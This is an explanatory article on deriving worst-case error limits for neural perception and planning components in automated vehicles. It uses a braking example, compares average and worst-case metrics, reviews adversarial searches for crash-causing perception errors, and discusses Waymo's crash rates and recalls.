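# Worst-case error limits for neural perception and planning: deriving them and testing a whole test set against them

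## What a worst-case error requirement says

A worst-case error requirement limits how wrong one component of a system may be in any single case, whereas most quality measures in machine learning concern its average error. Engineers wrote such limits for measuring instruments long before they used neural networks. The international vocabulary of metrology, which the joint committee JCGM maintains, calls this kind of limit the maximum permissible measurement error.

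Neural networks now estimate distances, recognise objects and choose paths in cars, aircraft and robots. In these systems, one large error at a bad moment can cause a crash, even if every other error is small. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of driver displays, cites the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe as cases in which a perception failure escalated while the driver was unaware of the danger.

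### What the components do and how they go wrong

According to *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023), a driving system is usually first divided into sense, plan and act. Perception, the sensing part, turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures range with laser light) into a model of the surroundings. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) describe this model as typically a list of objects, with one entry for each road user or other movable thing. The planning component uses the list to work out where the vehicle should go. *SafePlanner* (2026) distinguishes three phases of planning in Apollo, Baidu's driving software: a route, then a guided path, then a trajectory.

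A perception system may get a distance or speed wrong, miss an object, report a "ghost" object where the road is empty, or label a pedestrian as a cyclist. A planner may produce a wrong path or no path at all. *SafePlanner* found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 test cases and reduced them to 15 distinct ones, including failing to turn at an intersection and staying stopped behind the vehicle in front.

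In all of these, the *error* is the discrepancy between the component's output and a reference value, which the tester takes as true. The definition is much the same in Electropedia's *error* (2024), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. Reference values come from labels, better sensors or a simulator. A path has no single correct value, so people testing a planner measure something else, such as how far the path cuts into the clearance around an obstacle.

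### How an error becomes a hazard

An error in the object list can cause harm only if the vehicle acts on it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a stop sign to show how this can happen, following ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a system fault. A patch with a misleading pattern exposes a weakness in the network, the network misses the sign, and the car may drive on without stopping. In another example, a particular stop sign was not in the network's training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires a stop, the car still stops despite the error.

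Whether a perception error matters depends on the traffic around the car, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) points out, and on the planner that receives it. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) changed the detections that went into two published planners. The change altered one planner's safety score in only 5 of 1,440 traffic states, while the other planner was far more sensitive to the same detections. In turn, a controller that is provably safe with perfect perception loses that guarantee when an imperfect network supplies its input. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane in fog because the network has misjudged the lane's position.

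A planner needs its own error limits, because good perception is not enough either. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines single networks that turn camera images into a driving path, and finds that they fail to brake for obstacles they perceive. In one experiment, adding a stationary vehicle to the path in 24 reconstructed scenes raised the rate of front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five, even though the model could replan repeatedly as it approached. More accurate perception would not have prevented this increase.

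Papers disagree on how dangerous ghosts are. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) does not count them as safety-critical, because they lead to needless braking or swerving and mostly reduce comfort. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians in a simulator, rates braking for a ghost as possibly fatal, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. SMIRK's rating seems sounder wherever another car may be following closely. That rating also means a component may need two limits, one for errors that make the vehicle act too late and one for errors that make it act without cause.

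### A car, a stopped vehicle and 3.75 metres

A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its perception component estimates the distance, and the car brakes when the perceived distance falls to 32 m. It reacts in 0.5 s, decelerates at 6 m/s² and must stop at least 2 m short of the other vehicle.

The brakes respond to the perceived distance, so an overestimate makes the car brake late. If the estimate is 32 m when the true distance is 30 m, the car has only 30 m to stop. Reaction, braking and the 2 m gap take up 28.25 m of the estimated 32 m, so the component may overestimate the distance by at most 3.75 m.

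*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) bases a safety argument on nearly the same arrangement, in which a car travels at constant speed, the objects in its lane are stationary, and the car brakes fully once the estimated distance drops below a threshold. The paper defines the error as the estimated distance minus the true distance, so a positive error is the dangerous kind. An underestimate makes the car brake early, which may make it useless but, in this simple setting, never unsafe.

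### The requirement in symbols

Let S be a stated set of cases and x one case in it. The requirement is then:

> for every x in S: error(x) ≤ ε(x)

The right-hand side, ε(x), is the *allowed deviation*, the largest error at which the system still meets its safety goal. A case with error(x) > ε(x) is a *violation*. In the braking example, ε is 3.75 m only for that speed, trigger distance and road. At a higher speed or on wet asphalt, the same 32 m leaves less margin, so ε is written as a function of x. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, also ask for perception bounds that differ between driving situations.

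The formula also covers yes-or-no outputs. A missed object can count as error 1 and a detected one as error 0, with ε(x) = 0 wherever the safety goal depends on seeing the object. In every case, the limit must be precise. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a sample requirement that a car 50 m from a crossing must identify pedestrians there "in their correct position". Nobody can test this requirement until someone decides how far off a correct position may be; SMIRK's developers chose 50 cm. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) states that without requirements, any behaviour is acceptable and nothing is testable.

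The set S needs to be defined as carefully as ε. Its outer boundary is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small, covering only single-lane rural roads in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Within a test set, a *slice* is a subset that shares a condition, such as pedestrians at night. Slices matter because errors concentrate in some of them. On SMIRK's verification data, the detector missed the pedestrian in about 2% of all images containing one, but in 16% of those where the edge of the image cut the pedestrian off.

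A *test case* is one independent encounter or recorded clip, such as one approach to one stopped vehicle, and never an individual video frame. SMIRK's verification set holds 208,884 images from only 1,888 simulated runs. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues warn that little is known about how their errors depend on one another. For the braking example, error(x) is the overestimate when the perceived distance reaches 32 m. If the component never reports the stopped vehicle, there is no such moment, and the case counts as a violation.

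### Limits on the mean, a percentile or a probability

Suppose a tester records 1,000 approaches. The component overestimates the distance by 0.2 m in 999 of them and by 10 m in the other. With the 10 m error, the car brakes too late and hits the stopped vehicle at about 7 m/s. The limits in the table are invented, apart from the 3.75 m, but none is unusually lax.

| Limit on | Requirement | Result |
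|---|---|---|
| the mean | average error ≤ 0.5 m | met: 0.21 m |
| a percentile | 99% of errors ≤ 1 m | met: 99.9% are 0.2 m |
| a probability | chance of a violation ≤ 1% | met: 0.1% observed |
| every case | error(x) ≤ 3.75 m for all x | broken once |

With a limit on the mean, many small errors can offset a large one. A percentile limit does not restrict the size of errors beyond the percentile, so the 10 m error could be 30 m without changing the result. Like a worst-case requirement, a limit on the probability of a violation uses the allowed deviation, but it permits a certain share of violations.

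*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) puts worst-case and average loss on one scale, set by a probability ρ. For random disturbances of an input, it defines the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. At ρ = 0, this level is the worst-case loss, ignoring events of probability zero. The paper assigns the average loss to ρ = 1.

Real specifications mix the forms. SMIRK's developers set three requirements that allow a share of bad cases: 93% accuracy within 80 m, a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m, and, in 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian within 80 m missed in more than one image. They also set a worst-case requirement that the position error be at most 50 cm for every pedestrian within 80 m. On the verification data, the median position error was 1.0 cm, the 99th percentile 5.4 cm and the largest 12.8 cm, and the developers concluded in the safety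 case that the component satisfies the worst-case requirement.

That conclusion holds only for the pedestrians the component detected. A missed pedestrian has no estimated position, so it isn't counted among the position errors. Within 80 m, the detector missed the pedestrian in 210 images, and this number rose to 2,972 after a filter for unfamiliar objects rejected some of its detections. Read literally, the 50 cm requirement is violated by each of these misses. Anyone who writes a worst-case limit on a distance or position has to decide how to treat cases with no estimate.

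### Three claims and the evidence for each

A manufacturer who says the braking car "meets the 3.75 m limit" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

The claim may be that no case in this test set violated the requirement. This claim covers only tests that have already been run, so the evidence for it is the complete record of every case, with its error and its allowed deviation. Testers may choose the cases as they like and favour difficult ones, but they need good reference values. If the reference distance may itself be off by 0.3 m, testers cannot tell from a measured overestimate of 3.6 m whether the car stayed within its limit.

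The claim may instead be that the violation probability in operation is below some number p, with a stated confidence. This claim covers future encounters, so the test cases must be independent and must occur in proportions similar to those in real operation. A test set full of deliberately hard cases would need correction before it could support the claim. Someone also has to choose p before the test, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineering alone cannot determine it, because an acceptable failure rate is a public decision. The measured rate then has to be below p by a margin. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a maximum tolerable failure probability of 0.124 for a learned classifier and sets the limit on its miss rate in test at 0.1. Even after 1,000 independent approaches without a violation, a violation probability of about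 0.3% is still possible at 95% confidence.

A claim of this sort gives a figure for the whole vehicle. In an example by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a road has fewer than one stationary object per 100 km, and the chance that the distance estimate fails to trigger the brakes in time is below 0.001. Multiplying the two gives fewer than one collision per 100,000 km, though a collision remains possible.

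The remaining possible claim is that no input in a defined region can produce a violation. Testing supports this claim only if the tester can try every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) does this for networks whose inputs form a finite grid. It runs the network on every grid point and stores a correction for each wrong output. There are far too many possible camera images to test this way, so the evidence has to be a mathematical proof, which always rests on assumptions. For example, the bound in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a limit on how fast a function can change between neighbouring inputs.

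A search for bad inputs can refute this last claim with one example but cannot establish it, because the largest error found is only a lower bound on the largest possible error. The same problem arises for networks that run on wave-based hardware. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) finds bad devices within the manufacturing tolerances, but a rigorous upper bound over the full range of tolerances is still missing. A statistical statement about the 95th percentile would not replace that bound, because it leaves the error of the worst device unknown.

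The region also needs a mathematical description, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a fixed amount per pixel. An ODD is a description in words, and Abrecht and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify it down to the level of pixels. A proof about a region of sunny-road images is therefore not a proof about "clear daytime weather".

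## How good averages hide dangerous errors

Two detectors estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead on the same 10,000 frames, at 10 frames a second. Detector A overestimates it by 0.5 m in every frame. Detector B overestimates it by 10 m in 20 consecutive frames and by 0.2 m in the other 9,980.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| mean error | 0.50 m | 0.22 m |
| root-mean-square error | 0.50 m | 0.49 m |
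| 99th percentile | 0.50 m | 0.20 m |
| largest error | 0.50 m | 10 m |
| frames above 3.75 m | 0 | 20 |

B has the better mean, 99th percentile and, narrowly, root-mean-square error, even though squaring the errors gives extra weight to large ones. But only B's error exceeds the 3.75 m limit from the braking example. It does so for two seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s covers 30 m. Suppose those two seconds begin when a stopped vehicle is 40 m away. The car brakes when the estimated distance falls to 32 m, but by then the true distance is 22 m. The car needs 26.25 m to react and stop, so it hits the vehicle.

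A low mean limits large errors only loosely. Each frame with an error above 3.75 m adds more than 3.75 m to the sum of all errors, so a mean of 0.22 m over 10,000 frames leaves room for 585 such frames. Ruling out even one would require a mean of at most 0.375 mm, which is far finer than a car's sensors can measure.

### Why the average stays low

Easy cases in a test set can hide dangerous errors by lowering the average. If testers add 90,000 frames of quiet road on which B errs by 0.2 m, its root-mean-square error falls from 0.49 m to 0.24 m, but the 20 bad frames are still there. Recorded traffic contains many such easy cases. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake because of each missed object, and how much speed it would lose because of each falsely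 detected one. On two public collections of driving data, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

A detector's overall recall (the share of real objects it finds) can rise while its recall on a small group falls. In an invented test set with 9,900 pedestrians by day and 100 at night, a detector finds 9,801 by day and 60 at night, for an overall recall of 98.6%. After an update, it finds 9,850 by day but only 30 at night. Overall recall rises to 98.8%, while the miss rate at night goes from 40% to 70%. Real detectors also have large gaps between groups. On Argoverse 2, Kaul and colleagues measured a recall of 56% for cars and 30% for trucks with BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. Cars far outnumber trucks in such data, so the recall for both together would be close to the recall for cars.

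Averages also don't depend on the order of the frames. If B's 20 bad frames were scattered through the recording, one of them might fall when the car should brake. The next frame would be good, so the car would brake a tenth of a second late and lose 1.5 m, which is within the limit. The mean, the root-mean-square error and the percentile are the same whether the bad frames are scattered or consecutive, but only the consecutive run causes a crash.

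Counting failures by encounter instead of by frame partly corrects this. If the 10,000 frames come from 100 ten-second clips and the bad stretch falls within one clip, B fails in 1% of its test cases but only 0.2% of its frames. Real errors also come in long runs. In one Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion produced no detection within 2 m of the true position of a car in the test vehicle's own lane for about 16 s. The miss would have required only moderate braking, 2.4 m/s², because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Counting objects instead of frames can also mislead, because it gives a short-lived ghost the same weight as a persistent one. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint detector reported more ghost cars than the AB3DMOT system (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's ghosts lasted longer and accounted for about 50% more needless loss of speed in total.

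Standard detection scores give harmless and critical objects the same weight. Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes into account an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection, because a detector with high precision (the share of reported objects that exist) and high recall may still make a mistake that causes a severe accident. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe misdetections from unsafe ones, and lists missed objects and overestimated distances as typical unsafe errors.

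Finally, errors in opposite directions can cancel. A detector that overestimates distance by 4 m in half the cases and underestimates it by 4 m in the other half has a mean error of zero, yet half its cases are violations. Averaging absolute errors prevents this but discards the direction, so a detector that always overestimates by 4 m gets the same score as one that always underestimates by 4 m, although only the first is dangerous in the braking example.

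### A crash at a detection score of 0.98

Detectors A and B are hypothetical, so they don't show whether a real detector with excellent scores could fail so badly. To test whether high scores rule out such failures, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the highest-scoring sequence of perception errors that still makes a planner crash.

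The researchers' main score was the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is mean average precision, which combines precision and recall, and the other half measures how well the detected boxes match the real objects in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes. They used BEVFusion as their example of a good detector and linked its detections from frame to frame with a simple tracker. They trained a perception error model, which statistically imitates a detector's mistakes, on BEVFusion's output for nuScenes. Before the search began, they adjusted the system until 100 random samples from this model produced no collision in any of the five scenarios, so that it could cope with ordinary errors.

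The search ran in CARLA, a driving simulator. It introduced errors directly into the list of vehicles that the planner receives, and could shift, rotate or delete a vehicle.

In the first phase, the program deletes one vehicle at a time for the whole run and records which deletions cause a collision. For each of these vehicles, it then looks for the shortest gap in detection that still causes a collision, using binary search to find the latest start and then the earliest end. In the left-turn scenario, this left 48 missed detections and 330 correct ones, with a score of 0.93.

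The second phase starts from a crash and works towards better perception through small random changes. Each change replaces part of the gap with slightly displaced or rotated detections, and the program keeps it only if the score rises and the car still crashes. Starting from perfect perception would have achieved little, because the system tolerates small errors and nearly every attempt would have ended without a crash.

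The researchers attacked two planners. One computes a path by optimisation, while the other follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following. The table gives the results of the search for the highest detection score.

| Scenario | Planner | Missed detections | Correct detections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| following a car in its lane | path-following | 148 | 327 | 0.81 |
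| following a car that overtakes | path-following | 67 | 615 | 0.94 |
| overtaking with oncoming traffic | optimisation | 22 | 706 | 0.96 |
| right turn at a T-junction | optimisation | 27 | 600 | 0.97 |
| left turn across oncoming traffic | optimisation | 1 | 389 | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection among 390, together with position errors averaging 6 cm, was enough to cause a crash. Most of the attacks scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on nuScenes, so judged by the score alone, the perception that led to these crashes was better than the detector's usual performance.

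The 6 cm figure is an average over 389 detections. The errors were concentrated in the moments when the car was close to the vehicle it hit, while detections of vehicles not involved in the collision were almost perfect. Some attacks misled the tracker by shifting a vehicle's reported position step by step.

The researchers also tried a stricter score, which gives half its weight to the longest unbroken gap in any vehicle's track. This addresses the clustering problem, but the search still found crashes that scored well. In the overtaking scenario, it cut the missed detections to 2 and compensated with larger position errors, which averaged 21 cm instead of 10 cm.

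### Isolated points or a real risk

How much this matters for real driving depends on how often such sequences occur, and the paper's own results give reason to doubt that they are common. Sadeghi and colleagues randomly altered the successful attacks by switching some detections between found and missed and adding noise to the positions. With larger alterations, the share of runs that ended in failure dropped quickly, while the scores stayed high for longer. Most error sequences similar to a successful attack are therefore harmless.

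The attacks are plausible under the perception error model, with likelihoods between the 95th and 99th percentile of those for real BEVFusion output. But each likelihood is the density at one point, not a probability. A sequence that causes a crash can have a high density, yet crashes like it will almost never occur if hardly any neighbouring sequences also cause one. Calculating the probability of a crash would require integrating the density over all failing sequences, which nobody can do for a space this large.

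The researchers concede that they cannot show that the total probability of such failures exceeds an acceptable level, but they point out that nobody can show that it stays below that level either. Anyone who estimates the probability by drawing samples from an error model has to trust the model, whereas a crash found by search exposes a weakness in the planner even if the model's estimate of its frequency is wrong. If a reader finds the perception in these sequences obviously poor, the fault lies with the score that rated it so highly.

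The reply is correct but limited. The sampling that preceded the search could do little to rule out rare failures, since 100 runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about 3%. The experiment shows that a high score does not establish that a system is safe, but it does not estimate how dangerous the system is. A manufacturer who wants that estimate needs the separate methods for rare events.

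In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) moved the experiment from simulated scenes to real ones from nuScenes and used a planner that had learned from human driving. They objected that earlier error models treated each vehicle separately and so could not reproduce duplicate detections or errors that affect a group of parked cars together. Their model uses the whole scene. Their search varies the hidden variables that produce the errors, but keeps each one within a set number of standard deviations of its typical value.

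With typical errors in the style of one detector, BEVFormer, the planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes. When the search for harmful errors could move each variable by one standard deviation, this rose to 4.47%, and at three standard deviations to 6.20%, an increase of 85% over the typical case. In a comparison with another detector, DETR3D, the errors behind the successful attacks had medians and spreads similar to or smaller than those of the real errors, so collisions in this test did not require grotesque errors. The test does not show how often such errors occur, because a limit on each variable separately is weak evidence of how often all of them take harmful values at once. It also checked a single planned path of three seconds against the recorded traffic, so the planner had no chance to correct the path a moment later.

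### Scores weighted by the effect on the planner

A score that ignores how the planner responds to errors can be high before a crash, so an obvious repair is to include the planner in the score. Philion and colleagues did this in 2020 with the planning KL-divergence (PKL). They run a neural planner once on the detected objects and once on the true ones, and PKL measures how much the two plans differ. Missing a car in front of the vehicle raises PKL far more than missing one behind it, which barely changes the plan.

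Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that a change in the plan is a poor guide to harm. In their example, a car that makes a large detour around a cone that perception has misplaced changes its plan more than a car that swerves slightly and hits a real cone, but the second outcome is far worse. PKL, which measures the change in the plan, can also penalize harmless errors, as when the car passes an obstacle on the left instead of the right, though this is no worse. It gives no penalty if two ghost cones appear close to the car, one on either side, and the car drives straight on between them, although the perceived situation has become riskier.

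The alternative, named TIP after the paper's title, assumes a planner that assigns a utility to each action in each possible state of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A perception error then matters to the extent that it changes how the best action compares with another.

The paper illustrates this with a 2 m wide car approaching a cone on a 6 m wide road. The cone is actually between 2 and 3 m to one side of the car's centre. Driving on carries a penalty of 10 units if the cone is within 1 m of the centre and no penalty otherwise, while braking hard always carries a penalty of 5. With correct perception, driving on is better by 5 units. If perception places the cone between 0 and 1 m from the centre on the same side, the position error is 2 m and the decision reverses, with braking now appearing better by 5. If perception instead places the cone between 2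 and 3 m away on the opposite side, the position error is 5 m, but driving on still appears better by 5. Averaging position errors therefore gives more weight to the second mistake, although only the first changes the decision.

In general, let Δμ be the perceived distribution of the cone's position minus the true one, and ΔU the utility of driving on minus the utility of braking, as a function of that position. The part of the error that affects the decision is

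> critical part = (⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ / ‖ΔU‖²) · ΔU

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two functions at each position and adds up the products, and ‖ΔU‖² is ⟨ΔU, ΔU⟩. Li and Yang call this the planning-critical error and the rest of Δμ the planning-invariant error. In the cone example, ΔU is −5 within 1 m of the centre and +5 elsewhere, so ‖ΔU‖² = 25 × 6 = 150 and ⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ = −10. The squared length of the critical part is 100/150, or two thirds, and that of the whole error is 2. One third of the error is therefore critical. For the cone on the opposite side, ⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ = 0, and none of it is.

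PKL and TIP both correct the equal weighting of harmless and critical objects, and TIP also accounts for the direction of an error because it measures planning costs. But both give a value for a single situation, and anyone ranking detectors will usually average these values over a data set. A detector with a planning cost of 10 in 20 frames and 0 in the other 9,980 then gets a mean of 0.02. Averaging therefore brings back the problems of dilution, weak slices and clustering in time.

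*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* reports tests of a system that could switch to a perception mode that uses more compute. Switching in every traffic situation reduced one published planner's safety loss by 9.8% on average, but the loss got worse in 44% of the situations where it changed at all. Switching only in the best fifth of situations, chosen with hindsight, reduced the loss by 14.7%. Few situations were affected, so the percentages are rough, but the loss clearly got worse in many of them even though it improved on average.

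Planner-based scores also reflect the quirks of the planner used, and a new planner requires a new evaluation. Some researchers avoid this by using physical or geometric criteria. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses simple constraints on the detected boxes and checks the resulting score against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. Kaul and colleagues' braking and speed-loss figures need no planner either, but they depend heavily on how relevance is defined. About 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical on nuScenes were not in the test vehicle's path, because the method considers where vehicles could physically go and ignores lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the figures to find cases to examine more closely and advise against using them for certification.

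### The average of a whole fleet

The same problem appears when the average covers an operator's whole fleet. Hoss and colleagues call such a figure macroscopic, and one for a single vehicle in a single scene microscopic. The best-known macroscopic figure in driving is the crash rate per mile.

This rate is very good for the driverless cars of Waymo, an American robotaxi company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared them with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, whereas the figures for humans come from police records. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the reported incidents with highly automated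 vehicles passed or might have passed this test. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. The result depends partly on the researchers' judgement and applies only to the cars in the study.

During the same year, Waymo recalled its driving software for failures in particular conditions, including flooded roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, records that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This event would have counted as a success in a perception score, since the car had detected the water. The recall for flooded roads covered 3,791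 driving systems. While Waymo worked on a final remedy, it used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from places at higher risk of flooding.

The other case, a recall of 3,871 systems described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began to update the software on 16 June and had updated all cars capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

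The events of 19 April and 18 May show the same pattern as B's 20 bad frames, on the scale of a fleet. Thousands of cars run the same software, so a situation it cannot handle can produce the same mistake several times in one day, while the miles driven elsewhere keep the overall rate low. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous acts that don't end in a crash. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, dealt with Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses without causing a collision.

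This is consistent with the IIHS study, because a fleet can crash much less often than human drivers and still fail predictably at a flooded road. The crash rate helps a city decide whether such cars make its streets safer overall, but an engineer deciding whether the cars may drive in heavy rain needs the record of what they do at flooded roads.

### What averages are good for

Some decisions do depend on a total. The harm from needless braking for ghosts, for example, depends mostly on how often it happens and how long it lasts, so a sum over many cases is the right way to measure it. Error rates are also part of the evidence in a safety case. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a manufacturer who claims acceptable perception to report at least the rates of missed objects and of ghosts, as Hoss and colleagues note. Developers can also use the mean within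 a single slice to decide where to collect more training data.

Averages are also better than extremes for ranking similar detectors. In Kaul and colleagues' data, the worst missed car required braking at the 10 m/s² cap for every detector on both data sets, so the maximum did not distinguish them. The mean required braking per missed car varied little, from 2.01 to 2.53 m/s². The sum over all missed cars did distinguish the detectors, because it also reflects how many cars each one missed.

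An average also changes little from one sample to the next, which makes it suitable for comparing software versions every night. If detector B ran on another 10,000 frames and had no bad stretch, its mean error would fall from 0.22 m to 0.20 m, while its largest error would fall from 10 m to 0.2 m.

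## Working out how large an error the system can tolerate

Engineers find the allowed deviation by starting from the accident and working back to the component. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the unsafe outcome.
2. Write the condition under which the system avoids it.
3. Insert the erroneous estimate into that condition.
4. Solve for the error.
5. Subtract margins for the imprecision of the other components.

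For the braking car, the unsafe outcome is to stop less than 2 m from the stopped vehicle. Let v be the car's speed, t its reaction time, a its deceleration and g the gap it must leave. The car travels vt before the brakes take hold and v²/(2a) while they act. It therefore avoids the unsafe outcome if the true distance d, at the moment it decides to brake, satisfies

> d ≥ vt + v²/(2a) + g

At 15 m/s, the right-hand side is 7.5 + 18.75 + 2 = 28.25 m. The car doesn't know d, however. It brakes when its estimate, d + e, falls to the trigger distance D of 32 m, and at that moment the true distance is D − e. Putting D − e in place of d and solving for e gives

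> e ≤ D − vt − v²/(2a) − g = 32 − 28.25 = 3.75 m

The tolerable error depends on which outcome counts as unsafe, so the safety goal has to define that outcome before anyone calculates the limit. If only contact with the other vehicle counts as unsafe, g is zero and the car may overestimate the distance by up to 5.75 m. If the developers accept an impact at up to 5 m/s, the limit rises to 7.83 m.

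The amount to subtract in the last step depends on whether the other figures are worst-case or typical values. The 3.75 m is final if 15 m/s, 0.5 s and 6 m/s² are the worst values that the speed control, the computer and the brakes can produce. If they are only typical, and the car may be travelling at 15.2 m/s, react in 0.55 s and decelerate at 5.8 m/s², it needs 30.28 m, which leaves 1.72 m for error in the distance estimate. Calculating the three deductions separately and adding them up would leave 1.75 m, which is slightly too much because a faster car also travels further during the extra reaction time.

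### Errors that share one allowance

The 32 m trigger suits a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the speed sensor reads 15 m/s but the car is travelling at 16 m/s, the speed error alone uses up most of the allowance, leaving little for error in the distance estimate.

| True speed | Reaction | Braking | Needed, with 2 m gap | Allowed overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.00 m | 8.33 m | 15.33 m | 16.67 m |
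| 14 m/s | 7.00 m | 16.33 m | 25.33 m | 6.67 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.50 m | 18.75 m | 28.25 m | 3.75 m |
| 16 m/s | 8.00 m | 21.33 m | 31.33 m | 0.67 m |
| 17 m/s | 8.50 m | 24.08 m | 34.58 m | none (2.58 m short) |

At 17 m/s the car stops too close even with perfect perception, so the fault is in the trigger, and improving the detector cannot fix it.

The two errors therefore need a joint limit. If the true speed exceeds 15 m/s by s, the condition becomes

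> e + 3s + s²/12 ≤ 3.75

The distance may be 3.75 m too long if the speed is exact, or the speed may be about 1.2 m/s too high if the distance is exact. But if one team is given the full 3.75 m and another the full 1.2 m/s, both can meet their targets and the car can still hit the stopped vehicle at about 4.5 m/s. The allowance has to be divided between the two errors, for example 0.5 m/s for the speed and 2.2 m for the distance.

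Missed detections also use up the 3.75 m allowance, which equals 0.25 s of travel at 15 m/s. At 10 frames a second, each missed frame uses 1.5 m. The detector can therefore miss at most two consecutive frames around the trigger point, because a third would bring the total to 4.5 m. Two misses leave only 0.75 m for errors in the distance estimate.

Even two misses can be too many, because the count assumes that a frame arrives just as the car passes the 32 m mark. If a frame arrives just before the mark, the next one comes almost 1.5 m past it, and the car can then tolerate only one miss. Developers can avoid this complication by including the wait for the next frame in the reaction time.

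### A limit with a direction

The 3.75 m limit applies only to overestimates, because only they make this car brake late. It also doesn't need to hold when the stopped vehicle is far away. At a true distance of 80 m, an estimate of 90 m changes nothing, because the car wouldn't brake at either distance. The estimate has to be within this limit by the time the true distance is 28.25 m. Requiring an overestimate of at most 3.75 m at every distance is safe, but stricter than necessary far away, where distance is harder to estimate.

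The accuracy of real components also changes with the situation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls perception error "heteroskedastic" with respect to the state, which means that its spread depends on things such as the vehicle's position. An error limit that also depends on the state can be strict where strictness is needed and achievable.

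Underestimates also need a limit, because a car that always reports an obstacle at 10 m would satisfy the one-sided requirement but never reach its destination. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* rules out such solutions by requiring that a correction interfere with the original system as little as possible. Needless braking can also be dangerous. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues identify a highway collision after a sudden change of speed as a hazard, and derive from it the safety goal of preventing unintended acceleration and deceleration.

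The same procedure gives the second limit. Suppose the developers decide that full braking for a stopped vehicle more than 50 m away is unnecessary. At any true distance d above 50 m, the estimate must stay above 32 m, so the component must underestimate by less than d − 32. The limit is 18 m at a true distance of 50 m and 48 m at 80 m. The 50 m threshold depends on how closely other cars follow and how much abrupt braking passengers and regulators will accept, not on stopping distances.

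### Perception contracts

One line of algebra is enough for the braking car because it makes a single decision, but an aircraft on approach corrects its course many times a second, and each estimate affects where it will be when it makes the next one. A perception contract extends the idea of an allowed deviation to such systems. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed the method for lane keeping, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a landing aircraft and a racing drone.

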